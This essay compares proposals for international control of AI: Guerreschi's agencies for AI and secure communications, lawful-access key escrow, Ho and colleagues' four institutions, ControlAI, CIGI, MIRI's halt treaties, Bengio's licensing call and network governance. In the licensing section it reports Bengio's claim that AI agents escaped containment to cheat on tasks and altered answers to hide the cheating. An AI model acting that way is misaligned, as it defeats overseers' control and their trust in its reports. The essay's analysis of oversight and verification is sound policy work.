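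## Whether digital communications belong in the same organisation

Most proposals for international control of AI leave phones, messaging and social media to other bodies. Guerreschi's proposal includes them because of his association's earlier work on secure communications. *Case for a Trustless Computing Certification Body* (Guerreschi and Dhawan, 2018) proposed an independent body to certify phones and online services that even a state's hackers would struggle to break into. The association launched the Trustless Computing Certification Body in Geneva in June 2021, without any member states.

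AI became the project's main purpose in March 2023. According to the Trustless Computing Association's *Trustless Computing Certification Body*, a project page from October 2024, governments had been reluctant to face how exposed their communications were, while rapid progress in AI had created a demand for systems that people could trust. The association therefore prioritised control systems for AI over phones for diplomats, and made the certifier, renamed the IT Security Agency, one of its three proposed agencies. The joint mandate comes partly from this earlier project, but the sponsors also give three reasons for it.

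### Diplomacy, AI controls and social media

Ministers and diplomats have no common device on which they can talk confidentially with their foreign counterparts, so they save sensitive matters for meetings in person. Guerreschi thinks this slows down treaties, including any treaty on AI. His example is the Veto Initiative, under which the UN General Assembly holds a debate whenever a permanent member of the Security Council uses its veto. The ambassador of Liechtenstein, which led the initiative, said that Covid had delayed its approval by two years. Guerreschi concluded that remote communications in 2020 could not sustain important negotiations. They may well have been inadequate, but a short resolution with more than eighty supporting states involved few secrets, and the delegates may have needed informal conversation in person more than encryption.

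Governments can also build secure links without a world body, and they can agree on the equipment without agreeing on anything about AI. Washington and Moscow have had a hotline since 1963. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, held a workshop in Geneva in February 2026 on improving communications in a nuclear crisis.

The sponsors' argument about AI controls is stronger. Developers control their models with tests before release, filters while the model runs, activity logs and a mechanism for installing updates. A government that had accepted limits on AI would want to know that a rival's controls were real. The Trustless Computing Association argues that different alliances do not have equal confidence in even military-grade security. China and the United States would have little reason to rely on each other's certificates.

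The Trustless Computing Association announced in *Building Governance-Support Systems for Global AI Governance* (2024) that it had applied in October 2024 for a grant to work on this problem. The grant programme concerned "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", meaning hardware that checks whether a computation follows agreed rules. The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) lists some possible rules. The hardware could block computations of a certain size that lack a valid licence, build standard safety tests into large training runs, or verify that a developer had not used certain data, without revealing the data it did use. The report expresses confidence that some version is feasible but calls for more research on making it secure.

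Rival states might not need a common certifier for this. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design that does not rely on chips that both sides trust. Engineers could in principle add it to existing AI hardware using off-the-shelf parts. Confidential data would never leave the monitored site, and inspectors would check that the right devices were installed and correctly wired. If the design works, access to data centres will matter more than an international certificate.

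The third reason is political. Guerreschi argued in his 2023 call for a constituent assembly that whoever controls digital communications can sway public opinion, leaders and diplomats, and so can influence the people who would have to approve and run the new organisation. AI systems choose what people see on social media. Guerreschi traces the threat to the American election of 2016, when, he wrote, states and other groups stepped up their use of chatbots, troll farms and deepfakes.

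Guerreschi wanted the agency to regulate AI and social media providers shortly after its creation, while engineers were still developing the secure devices. Providers would have to:

- offer a paid service as the default alternative to one funded by advertising, and give subscribers full control over the algorithms that rank their feeds or filter a chatbot's replies;
- confirm every user's identity as thoroughly as a bank does, while still allowing pseudonyms;
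- make users identify any content in their posts that came from an AI or another person, along with its source, with strong legal liability for those who did not.

Some evidence supports labelling. The World Economic Forum (2025) reports research in which AI was much less persuasive when people knew they were dealing with an AI. But that research concerned conversations with a machine, and Guerreschi's rule would mostly affect posts that people pass on to each other. An argument can also convince people who know that a machine wrote it.

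### The devices and the certificate

The association has designed two products around the same basic computer. Seevik Net is a mobile device two millimetres thick, which a diplomat would carry in a leather wallet or have built into the back of an ordinary smartphone. The diplomat would still use the smartphone for everything else. Seevik Controls would apply the same technology to AI and other critical systems to handle access, security monitoring, compliance, updates to firmware (a device's built-in software) and what the association calls "AI value systems".

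Both would have to meet the rules in the Trustless Computing Association's *Trustless Computing Paradigms*. "Trustless" means that users should not have to trust any person, company or component without verification. The rules are designed for attackers who would spend hundreds of millions of dollars to corrupt a product between design and delivery. The designs of all critical parts must therefore be open to public inspection, and engineers must remove features until experts can examine everything that remains. Five trained citizens would join technicians to watch the six to eight critical stages of chip-making, even if only older factories allowed this. Workers would assemble the devices behind glass on a busy street, with a live video stream.

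In June 2023 Guerreschi estimated that all this would cost less than CHF 100 million and take less than two years, and that each device would cost under CHF 200 in large-scale production. He reasoned that secure, well-tested open designs already existed and that the devices did not need to be fast. By October 2024 the association had a proof-of-concept device, an outline of the certifier's governance and a design for much of the supply chain. It wanted at most seven states and five organisations as founding partners and planned to charge them an average of CHF 2 million each. This would raise up to CHF 24 million, about a quarter of the upper estimate.

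The method suits a simple messaging device much better than AI. Leading models run on thousands of the newest and most complicated chips, and nobody can make a model easy to inspect by removing features. The sponsors recognise this, so they would certify the control systems and not the model itself. But trustworthy control systems at a data centre only establish who could use the model, not what it will do. Guerreschi and Dhawan had been more careful in 2018, when they spoke only of certifying the "deterministic" parts of AI systems, those that always respond to the same input in the same way.

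Rival states would also have to accept the certifier. The Trustless Computing Association's *Governance* describes an assembly of 75 to 85 members, in which states and intergovernmental organisations would hold only 30 per cent of the decision-making power. Randomly chosen citizens, former members of parliament and a scientific and ethical board would have 15 per cent each, and interest groups, users and technology companies would share another 20. These shares total only 95 per cent. The bigger obstacle is the association's neutrality rule, under which an application from the United States, China or Israel waits until all three have applied. Any one of them could therefore keep the other two out by not applying, and the certifier would then lack the United States and China, the two countries whose AI matters most.

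### How lawful access would work

The certified devices would come with lawful access, a procedure that lets authorities read otherwise protected communications under legal safeguards. The sponsors believe governments will not tolerate secure devices without it. Guerreschi and Dhawan hoped including it would "stave off" a ban.

The provider would split a user's encryption keys into parts that are useless alone, a technique called secret sharing, and keep them in guarded rooms in at least three countries. Nobody could reach the computers in these rooms remotely. To enter, staff would need at least five randomly chosen local citizens, a lawyer and two system administrators to be present and approve. At least ten other citizens, watching by video, would also have to approve.

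If the local government asked for someone's data, the jurors would check that the court order was valid and not plainly unconstitutional, but would not judge the evidence. The governance plan adds two randomly chosen members of parliament to the jury. It would recruit 15 citizens every three months and call ten of them when a request arrived, and the jury would begin once five had arrived. A foreign government's request would go first to a Judicial Board of 15 experts in international law, civil rights and public security, who had all held high office, such as a seat on a supreme court. The board would also examine the evidence, and would test the request against Swiss law, international human rights and the laws of both countries involved. If the board approved the request, it would tell the jury which data to release.

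A technical limit would also cap the number of users whose data anyone could extract in a given period, to prevent mass surveillance. If someone tried to force the jurors to cooperate, a qualified majority of them could trigger a "scorched earth procedure" that would physically destroy the keys and data in their room.

The association's two descriptions of the split keys are inconsistent. It says that attackers who prevailed in one country would have only a third of the keys they needed and would have to prevail in the other two as well, which implies that all three parts are necessary. It also says that after the jurors destroy everything in one room, the data will remain available in the others, which implies that two parts are enough. If two are enough, two allied countries could combine their parts and read the messages, because the full rules require only that one of the three be outside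 the others' military or intelligence alliance.

The procedure also looks impractical on a large scale. Assembling five citizens, a lawyer and two administrators is reasonable for a few sensitive cases, but Meta and Google each receive hundreds of thousands of government requests for user data a year. Guerreschi wants his network eventually to serve all citizens and replace today's social media, so it could face similar numbers.

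### The cryptographers' objection and the sponsors' reply

Cryptographers have argued since the 1990s that giving the authorities a way to read encrypted messages gives others one too. In the usual scheme, called key escrow, a device encrypts the key to a message twice, once for the recipient and once for a third party who can unlock it for the police. *Keys Under Doormats* is the best-known paper against such schemes, and *Recitation 25*, an MIT teaching note on it, credits it with influencing the Obama administration's decision not to pursue them. The security specialist Bruce Schneier's first objection to one such plan, in *Ray Ozzie's Encryption Backdoor* (2018), is that nobody can keep the store of keys safe.

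*The Ongoing Crypto Wars* (Preneel, 2026) supports the cryptographers with cases in which outsiders exploited access routes. In 2004 and 2005 intruders used the wiretapping functions in Vodafone's Greek network to listen to about a hundred phones, including the prime minister's. In 2024 investigators found that Chinese hackers known as Salt Typhoon had broken into American telephone companies' networks, including systems that handle court-ordered wiretaps. Preneel works at the Belgian university KU Leuven, and the association lists the university's cryptography laboratory as a research partner.

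The sponsors' fullest answer is the Trustless Computing Association's *Calls for lawful access mechanisms, the need for much better IT security* (2020). It concedes that there is no way to mandate access to today's ordinary technology without unacceptable harm to privacy. But it argues that critics are defending a privacy that does not exist, because intelligence agencies denied lawful access have secretly weakened everything else, from chips to operating systems. It concludes that privacy and lawful access are a "both or neither" challenge for high-security systems, and that the same open designs and citizen oversight must protect both.

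In *Trustless Computing, Lawful Access and "backdoors"*, Guerreschi accepted that the access route would add some risk but claimed that his devices would still be much safer overall than anything on the market. This may be true, but it compares a carefully built device that has an access route with badly built ones that do not. The natural comparison is with the same device without the access route. An early version of the Trustless Computing Association's plan included a class of service in which only the user could reach the keys, which by Guerreschi's own reasoning would have been safer for its users.

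The case for access assumes that governments will leave a secure device alone if they can get into it lawfully. Police forces might, since they would receive reliable evidence that stands up in court. Intelligence agencies have less reason to. The Trustless Computing Association accepts that powerful states would have to give up hacking these devices at will and would need an international body's permission to intercept, for example, a Swedish parliamentarian's communications. An agency that wants to read a foreign minister's messages knows that such a body would refuse, so it would still want another way in. Being based in Switzerland does not by itself prevent this. By the association's account, some 130 countries bought compromised encryption machines from Crypto AG, a Swiss company that the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned.

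Criminals can use something else. CERT.at's *Lawful access to encrypted data* (2026), from Austria's computer emergency team, points out that people who are free to write or download software can evade any access scheme. The association made the same criticism of the Clipper Chip, an American escrow device of 1993, asking why criminals would use it instead of foreign products, and the same question applies to Seevik Net.

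Lear (2025), in *Alice and Bob Don't Live Here Anymore*, seeks a compromise and observes that officials and engineers may have quite different ideas of what counts as a catastrophic failure. Diplomats, though, would find the dispute hard to avoid. The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations makes their official correspondence inviolable, and a foreign ministry would need a very good reason to store its keys where a jury in another country could help release them.

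### The elliptic-curve seeds

A long dispute about an American encryption standard supports the sponsors' claim that states and experts distrust what a single government certifies. Elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects much of the web, relies on a curve defined by an equation with particular constants. Someone who knew that certain curves had a secret weakness could do great damage by getting one of them into a standard.

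The US standards institute, NIST, published a widely used set of curves in 2000. Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, explains that the designers began with an arbitrary number called a seed, scrambled it with a public function called SHA-1, and derived some of a curve's constants from the result. Because nobody can predict the output of such a function, the designers could not choose the constants directly. Anyone could repeat the calculation and confirm that the constants came from the seed. But the seeds had come from the National Security Agency (NSA), where Jerry Solinas generated them in 1997, and the agency did not explain how.

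This left a gap, because if one curve in a million had a weakness that only the NSA knew about, the agency could have tried seeds until one produced such a curve. BADA55 (2014), a set of slides on the problem, reproduces a message that makes this argument and suggests the agency might manage a billion attempts. The message's writer wondered why the designers had not started from the digits of pi, which nobody could suspect, and asked, "Do they want to be distrusted?" In 2005 the Brainpool group published curves with seeds from pi and e.

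*A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma* recounts how supporters of a rival method had already accused the NSA in the early 1990s of hiding a back door in another standard it had designed. In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden indicated that the agency had subverted a standard for generating random numbers, which NIST later withdrew. NIST could not clear up the question of the curves. *Origin of FIPS 186-4 Elliptic Curves over Prime Field SEED Parameters* reports that when Weis requested records on the subject, NIST replied in 2019 that it had none.

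According to one recollection from inside the NSA, the seeds came from a joke phrase, and people spent years trying to guess it. Valsorda offered a reward in 2023. On 16 October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins*, that one of its internal models had found the answer in under half an hour. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator that took its starting value from the computer's clock. Valsorda reported that month, in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, that he had reproduced the result. The finding makes a back door much less plausible.

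For 26 years the designers had not explained where the seeds came from, which drew suspicion to a standard that was probably sound. This supports the association's emphasis on open procedures. It is weaker support for a new intergovernmental organisation, since the Brainpool group explained its seeds simply by publishing how it chose them. Most of the world used the American curves despite the doubts, while China wrote its own standard. Separate standards work tolerably for encryption because each country mainly needs to protect its own messages, but they would not work for an AI treaty, under which each side would have to rely on evidence from equipment in the other's data centres.

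### The case for keeping the fields apart

Digital communications already have international institutions. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, sets technical standards and has begun to discuss the security of AI. At one of its events, according to the ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact*, Atlas Computing presented the same hardware guarantees that Guerreschi's association wanted to work on. States can request electronic evidence from each other under the Council of Europe's 2001 Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, and in 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a cybercrime convention with similar procedures. The proposed Judicial Board would add another route for these requests, and somebody would have to decide which took precedence.

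The Paris Peace Forum's *Forging Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (2025) favours adapting existing cybersecurity frameworks to attacks that use AI, drawing on two decades of experience. Guerreschi has little faith in this approach because he sees existing intergovernmental organisations as mere forums, whose veto and unanimity rules prevent them from even proposing what is needed. He has a point about their speed, but a new organisation that covered the same subjects would face the same disagreements.

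The rule on verified identity shows the difficulty with free expression. A pseudonym hides a dissident from other users, but not from whoever holds the list of names. South Korea required large websites to verify users' identities before letting them post, and in 2011 hackers stole the details of some 35 million users of two popular services. The country's Constitutional Court struck down the rule the following year, partly because it had not noticeably reduced illegal posts. The US Supreme Court has protected anonymous political writing under the First Amendment, which a treaty cannot override.

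The IT Security Agency would hold several such powers. It would require verified identities, rule on access to private messages, and certify systems that scan people's conversations with chatbots and flag serious crimes. It would also write the rules for Facebook and X while running its own social platform, Seevik Net, to try to replace them. Once 2,000 people were using certified services, Seevik Net would let them publish, rate and comment on posts, under rules based on the certifier's statute.

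The Harnessing AI Risk Initiative adopted the principle of subsidiarity, under which the organisation does only what others cannot reliably do. That is a reason to leave digital communications out. Controlling dangerous AI arguably requires an international organisation, because a single careless country could harm all the others. Social media can mostly be regulated without one, and the European Union already regulates large platforms within its own borders.

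In *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, Stauffacher (2026) argues that a binding agreement should cover only extreme dangers that cross borders and leave rules about content and data to each state. He warns against using such an agreement to pursue wider regulatory ambitions. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026*, from the NYU Center on International Cooperation (2026), suggests a softer way to handle both subjects in the same talks. It proposes a declaration on content authenticity, elections and the duties of platforms, separate from a framework for testing frontier AI, so that a government could accept one without the other.

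A treaty that covered both AI and digital communications would give each government more reasons to refuse. Two-thirds of the US Senate would have to approve it, and China, which censors its internet heavily, would have to accept the same text on feeds and speech. The UN took five years to agree on a convention on cybercrime alone. The Harnessing AI Risk Initiative also wants more than fifty states, with at least half the world's population and economic output, before it sets a date for a constituent assembly. A broad mandate can also attract members. A small country with no AI industry might join for the secure phones. The association reported interest from more than 15 states in its earlier project, but that interest did not lead to membership, and the association complained of their hesitation.

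The campaign has since moved towards a narrower aim. The Trustless Computing Association's *Announcement of the Coalition for a Baruch Plan of AI* (2024) calls for an organisation for AI, and Guerreschi's early 2026 appeal for an American-Chinese treaty makes no case for a communications agency. Negotiators could still use the certifier's methods to check AI hardware without giving an international body any say over what people post.

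## Proposals for separate bodies or a narrower one

Guerreschi proposes putting rule-making, AI development and secure communications into one organisation. Most other designers of international AI institutions divide these jobs among several bodies or leave some out. Some do so to copy institutions that already work, and others because they believe that nobody, including an international laboratory, can yet build the most advanced AI safely.

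### Four models from 2023

Much of this debate goes back to July 2023, when Ho, Barnhart and colleagues published *International Institutions for Advanced AI*. The eleven authors included Yoshua Bengio and staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They first listed eight functions that states might need at the international level. Four concern technology: safety research, expert consensus on risks and opportunities, the development of frontier AI, and access to it. The other four concern rules: setting safety standards, helping governments apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips. They then grouped these functions into four model institutions.

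The Commission on Frontier AI would be an intergovernmental body, like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), that brings experts together to assess what advanced AI can do and how to manage its risks. It would inform policy without prescribing it. Ho and colleagues wanted a clear buffer between its scientists and politicians, which is a good reason to keep it separate from any body that makes rules. They doubted that it could match the IPCC because research on the risks of advanced AI was thin, while a recent IPCC assessment had 234 authors who drew on 14,000 papers. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly decided to create a 40-member scientific panel on AI, so this part of the design now has a rough counterpart.

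An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set the standards, help governments apply them, and might monitor compliance, by methods ranging from self-reporting to inspections of large data centres. States could run it alone or share control with companies and civil society. Sharing control would bring in technical knowledge that governments lack, but would give companies a say in their own regulation. One precedent is the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets safety standards and checks how well states apply them. Countries can close their airspace to flights from states that fall short. Ho and colleagues suggested that countries could similarly refuse to import AI from states without a certificate.

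Closing a market is the closest the paper comes to enforcement. None of the four functions in its category "International Rulemaking and Enforcement" involves punishing anyone. Closing a market puts pressure on a country that wants to sell AI abroad, but it would do little to stop a government building AI for its own army.

The Frontier AI Collaborative is the closest of the four models to Guerreschi's Lab. It would be a partnership of governments and companies that bought, commissioned or built leading AI and gave more of the world access to it. Ho and colleagues compared it with Gavi, which buys vaccines for poorer countries, and with the Atomic Development Authority proposed in 1946. As in Guerreschi's plan, access could be a reward for accepting restrictions. But sharing powerful general-purpose systems might also spread their dangers. The Collaborative might therefore have to exclude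 states likely to misuse them, which could well be the states whose AI programmes other states most wanted to restrain.

The last model, the AI Safety Project, would be a research centre on the scale of CERN, with its own computing power and access to companies' models. Its staff would study how to make AI reliable and hard to misuse rather than compete to build the most capable systems. It would not have to be intergovernmental. Ho and colleagues expected the American and British governments, AI companies and civil society groups to lead it at first. They worried that it would draw safety researchers away from the companies that most needed them, so they proposed dual appointments. Companies might also refuse access to their models because visiting researchers could copy them, but some of the research could use older models or limited access.

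Ho and colleagues grouped functions into the four bodies according to which seemed to support each other and had precedents. They did not claim that this grouping was the best or argue that the bodies had to be independent of one another. They left open whether existing organisations could do the work, and noted that the Safety Project could merge with either the Commission or the Collaborative. They did not suggest merging the Governance Organization with the Collaborative, the combination central to Guerreschi's design.

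Governments can agree on a scientific panel much more easily than on inspections of their data centres. If separate bodies handle the two, a deadlock over inspections need not delay the panel.

### Treaties with several bodies

Andrea Miotti, the founder of the campaign group ControlAI, has worked on proposals for both a single body and a divided one. In November 2023 Miotti and Wasil drafted *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, which would limit the computing power that anyone could use to train an AI. States would promise to develop ways to enforce the cap, share information about risks, and negotiate in good faith over one international organisation for monitoring, enforcement and research. This makes the treaty easier to sign, but it leaves the organisation, the most contentious part, to be settled afterwards. The atomic talks that began in 1946 never produced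 a treaty text.

ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* (2024) divides the work among an international regulator (the International AI Safety Commission), a joint research body called GUARD and an International AI Tribunal. The plan has three phases, and these institutions belong to the second. In the first, each country would pass laws that together should prevent superintelligence for 20 years. National regulators would license models above a certain size, and could halt a training run, withdraw a licence or dissolve a company. In the second phase, the international bodies would prevent secret projects or rivalry between states from making this arrangement collapse. In the third, scientists would learn to measure intelligence and to build powerful AI that people could control.

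The plan keeps a joint research body because ControlAI wants transformative AI eventually. It uses international institutions because ControlAI wants states to coordinate the response and fears what might happen if one power imposed it on the rest. One early reader compared the plan to a Manhattan Project for intelligence with a ban on competitors. He suggested that GUARD sell shares and subscriptions to make the plan more acceptable to industry. That would expose GUARD to the same commercial pressures as Guerreschi's Lab.

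Other readers questioned how narrow the first phase was. One of its rules forbids AI systems from improving other AI systems. A critic thought the rule would be either too unpopular to pass or too weak to matter. ControlAI replied that it covered only "found systems", which developers obtain by mathematical optimisation instead of writing the code themselves, and so did not affect most software. Another reader pointed out that this definition seemed to include ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI system.

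Starting with national laws avoids a long wait for a treaty, but the first countries to act would be at a disadvantage while others carried on without such laws. The plan also relies on regulators who can defy politicians. Such independence would be especially difficult to achieve in China, where agencies answer to the Communist Party, so international inspectors would have to make up for the lack of it.

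The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (2024), from the Canadian think tank CIGI, matches institutions to levels of danger. A framework convention is a treaty that sets out general aims and leaves the binding details to later agreements, called protocols. CIGI's protocol might sort AI into four tiers:

- low-risk AI, which would need no international rules;
- higher-risk AI, which would need a licence under common safety standards;
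- very high-risk AI, which only a joint international laboratory could develop and run;
- AI that poses an extreme risk to humanity, which nobody could develop until sufficient safety measures existed.

A council would make political decisions, a commission would give scientific advice, and an agency would set standards and monitor how states applied them. The laboratory would do joint research, and an adjudication mechanism would settle disputes. CIGI wanted to use existing bodies for these tasks where possible. The laboratory's monopoly on very high-risk AI is closer to the Baruch Plan than Guerreschi's texts since 2024 have been, but CIGI would divide the powers of the 1946 Authority among several bodies.

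States could also do without a new central body and rely on the AI safety institutes that several governments have founded since 2023. A treaty would set a computing threshold, and a network of institutes would audit any developer above it and order a pause if the risks were unacceptable. This would be quicker to set up, but each institute answers to its own government, which might not want its leading company stopped.

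### A halt with no laboratory

A proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, leaves out development altogether. MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published it in November 2025 as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under their draft, states would stop general AI from becoming more capable, possibly for decades, but people could keep using existing models.

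Scher and colleagues reject proposals for a joint global project, along with every other plan that would let development continue. They argue that nobody, "including regulators or an international standards body", knows how to align advanced AI with human values. A joint laboratory could reduce the pressure to race, but if they are right, its engineers would be no better able to control a superintelligence than those in a private company. This is a serious objection to Guerreschi's Lab, although its strength depends on how hard alignment is, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that experts disagree widely about that.

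The agreement measures training by the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. It prohibits any new training run above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one. Some developers had already exceeded the upper limit. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about three times that much computation.

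A Coalition Technical Body would administer these limits. Its Director-General would serve a four-year term, renewable once, and would oversee several divisions, including those for tracking chips, verifying their use, controlling research and handling intelligence from member states. The staff would keep a list of approved training methods and could pause a training run if the model showed worrying abilities.

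They would also have to revise the limits, because better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. After four years, a model trained within an unchanged limit could match one that would have needed 81 times as much computation at the start. The Director-General could therefore change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the coalition's governing council approved it.

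Scher and colleagues write that their arrangement "centralizes only those few functions which must be centralized". The United States and China would each check compliance separately, using their own intelligence agencies, and the Technical Body would share everything it learned with them. They argue that neither government would trust an international staff to watch the other, and that both would want to give up as little autonomy as possible. States would also impose any punishments, from sanctions upwards.

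The conditions that Scher and colleagues suggest for lifting the restrictions include years of success in solving alignment problems, agreement among experts that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious, globally monitored AI development project. A joint laboratory could therefore come at the end of the process, whereas Guerreschi would found one at the beginning. The 2026 conference version of the paper by Scher and colleagues mentions a public statement that sets a similar test and that tens of thousands of people had signed by the end of 2025. The statement calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and strong public support for it.

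### A world agency or a council of two

MIRI has also published a draft with a quite different form of government, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by the institute's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would create an International Superintelligence Agency. All member states would meet at least once a year to decide policy and the budget, with one vote each. An Executive Council of 15 would have five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for states elected by region. The council would take most decisions by majority, with no vetoes. A Technical Secretariat would have the same divisions as the Coalition Technical Body, but its own staff would do the monitoring.

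This draft is probably the older one. In an August 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher still proposed an international body to monitor AI development and enforce the bans. The November agreement also mentions an "International Superintelligence Agency" once, though it no longer creates one.

In the November version, the Executive Council has only two members at first, the United States and China. It can act only by consensus, and either member can veto what the Technical Body decides. The two governments may invite others to join the council or sit in on its debates. Scher and colleagues say the small membership reflects where power over AI lies and lets the council change the rules quickly.

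The change would greatly affect everyone else. Under the newer draft, a French company that wanted to train a medium-sized model would normally need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on its premises. Under the older draft, the company would have applied to the agency and could have gone ahead after 30 days unless the agency refused or asked for more time. The agency would have kept the details confidential unless it found a violation, whereas the newer draft's Technical Body would share them with the American and Chinese governments.

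Scher and colleagues, unlike Guerreschi, expect nearly all states to accept rules they had no part in making. They rely on the two countries' influence, the offer of access to AI chips and, if necessary, sanctions. That may work on small states, but the European Union and India are less likely to accept such rules.

The veto causes a more basic problem. A state that suspects a secret project can ask for a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to a site that the inspected state may never have declared. The council must approve the visit by consensus, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. Baruch wanted to abolish this kind of protection in 1946. The older draft avoids it by letting a majority of the council order inspections. Both superpowers would probably reject that rule, since the other members could then vote to send foreign inspectors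 into their laboratories.

MIRI's plan is more realistic about Taiwan than Guerreschi's, which depends on Taiwan joining the Lab. China does not recognise Taiwan as a state and would object. Scher and colleagues note that Taiwan is outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but admits international inspectors through an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. They propose a similar arrangement for chips.

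Both of MIRI's drafts put all their rules into a single text, but a footnote in each notes that nuclear weapons rules came through several treaties. A conference adopted the International Atomic Energy Agency's statute in 1956, the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, and the United States and the Soviet Union signed the START treaty on their arsenals in 1991, after nine years of intermittent talks. MIRI likewise expects different agreements to cover different parts of its plan. States could then keep the rules they had already agreed on even if they could not agree on the next ones.

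The nuclear example is less encouraging about speed, because the first and last of these agreements were 35 years apart. Scher and colleagues cite forecasts that AI could automate AI research between 2028 and 2033. They therefore propose starting with transparency measures and building up to the full agreement, but concede that in mid-2025 neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to accept a halt.

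The halt in MIRI's plan is supposed to last until researchers have solved alignment, but the coalition has no institution for that research, such as the AI Safety Project that Ho and colleagues propose. The older draft allowed states to make voluntary contributions to the research, but the budget article of the newer draft omits this. A separate research centre could do the work without giving the coalition a laboratory that raced to build more capable systems.

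### Licences for frontier AI

Bengio, who had worked with Ho on the four models, addressed the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026 (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). He said that AI agents from leading companies had recently escaped containment to cheat on tasks, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide the cheating. He also said that the companies admitted the risks were catastrophic but had no convincing technical solutions, and used being locked in a race as an excuse.

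Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Yoshua Bengio urges UN Security Council to license frontier AI* that Bengio wanted frontier AI to be strictly licensed, as nuclear power is. A week earlier, in RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026), he had called for guardrails similar to nuclear arms controls.

Arms control limits what governments may possess and depends on them checking each other. A nuclear power station's licence binds its operator, who must satisfy a regulator that the reactor is safe before starting it. National regulators issue these licences, so the comparison with nuclear power fits national licensing under shared standards better than a new world authority. An international body that issued the licences itself would be more like the Atomic Development Authority.

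Under licensing, companies would continue to develop AI but would first have to make the case that it was safe. This would require neither an international laboratory nor an agency for secure communications. The effect would depend largely on what evidence the regulator accepted. No company can currently prove that a highly capable model is safe, so requiring proof would amount to a ban much like MIRI's. If the regulator instead accepted tests for particular dangerous abilities, development would continue, but the tests might miss some risks. A regulator could begin with the stricter standard and relax it as safety research advanced, which would be simpler than renegotiating a treaty.

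Licensing works least well across borders, because developers would be drawn to countries with lenient regulators. The Security Council could require every state to adopt common standards, unless a permanent member vetoed the resolution. Without a resolution, states would have to agree on standards and find a way to check that national regulators applied them. Ho and colleagues designed their Governance Organization for much the same task.

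### The functions compared

Of these designs, only Guerreschi's has an agency for secure communications. Scher and colleagues provide for protected channels, but only for whistleblowers to report violations. The designs also differ on who should build advanced AI, and most leave at least some enforcement to states.

| Proposal | Standards | Inspection | Enforcement | Development | Secure communications |
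|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-agency proposal (Guerreschi) | AI Safety Agency | AI Safety Agency, using controls certified by the IT Security Agency | AI Safety Agency | The Lab, alongside private companies | IT Security Agency |
| Ho and colleagues | Governance Organization | Possibly the Governance Organization | States, by restricting trade and access | Possibly the Collaborative, alongside private companies | None |
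| *A Narrow Path* | International commission and national regulators | International commission and national regulators | National regulators, with a tribunal for disputes | GUARD | None |
| *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* | Standards agency | Standards agency | Political decisions by a council, disputes to adjudicators | Joint laboratory for very high-risk AI, licensed developers below that | None |
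| Scher and colleagues | Coalition Technical Body, subject to American and Chinese vetoes | The United States and China, coordinated by the Technical Body | Member states | None at the frontier during the halt | None |
| If Anyone Builds It | Technical Secretariat, subject to a majority of the council | International Superintelligence Agency | Member states, with review by the council | None at the frontier during the halt | None |
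| Bengio | Conditions of the licence | Licensing authority | Refusal or loss of the licence | Licensed companies | None |

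## The case for leaving power with states

Even the narrower designs would give an international body some authority over what states and their companies do with AI. Many governments and researchers would rather leave that authority with states. Some think a central agency would be too slow, some think it would be too powerful, and others expect hostile governments to use it to hold back the honest ones.

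### A network of overlapping forums

Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, defend the present patchwork of international forums. Writing for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, they call efforts to consolidate AI governance "premature and ill-suited". They argue that AI changes too quickly and has too many uses for any one body to keep up with it.

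Kerry and colleagues think international forums can work like the internet, which has no central governing body and routes traffic around broken links. If talks stall in one forum, governments can continue them in another. Forums can also try different answers at once and copy whatever succeeds. A central agency would be a single point of failure, because bureaucracy or a quarrel between its members could stop its work. The atomic talks of 1946 to 1949 had this weakness, since one disagreement between the United States and the Soviet Union held up everything else.

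Their best example began in 2016, when Japan proposed that the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, study AI. The work passed to the OECD, a larger group of mostly wealthy countries, which in 2019 adopted principles that 44 countries came to support. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the G7 took only about a year to agree on a code of conduct for companies that develop advanced models. By early 2025, 49 other governments had joined a group of supporters, and the OECD had built a system for companies to report on how they applied the code.

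Kerry and colleagues also point to ICANN, the non-profit corporation that manages internet domain names. The American government gave up its last formal link with ICANN, whose board now answers to the internet's "stakeholders", and the arrangement has lasted. They admit that AI raises much wider political questions than domain names do, and that the internet's openness helped harmful information to spread and left security holes that engineers had to fix afterwards. The last concession is serious because a sufficiently dangerous AI system might not leave anyone the chance to fix it.

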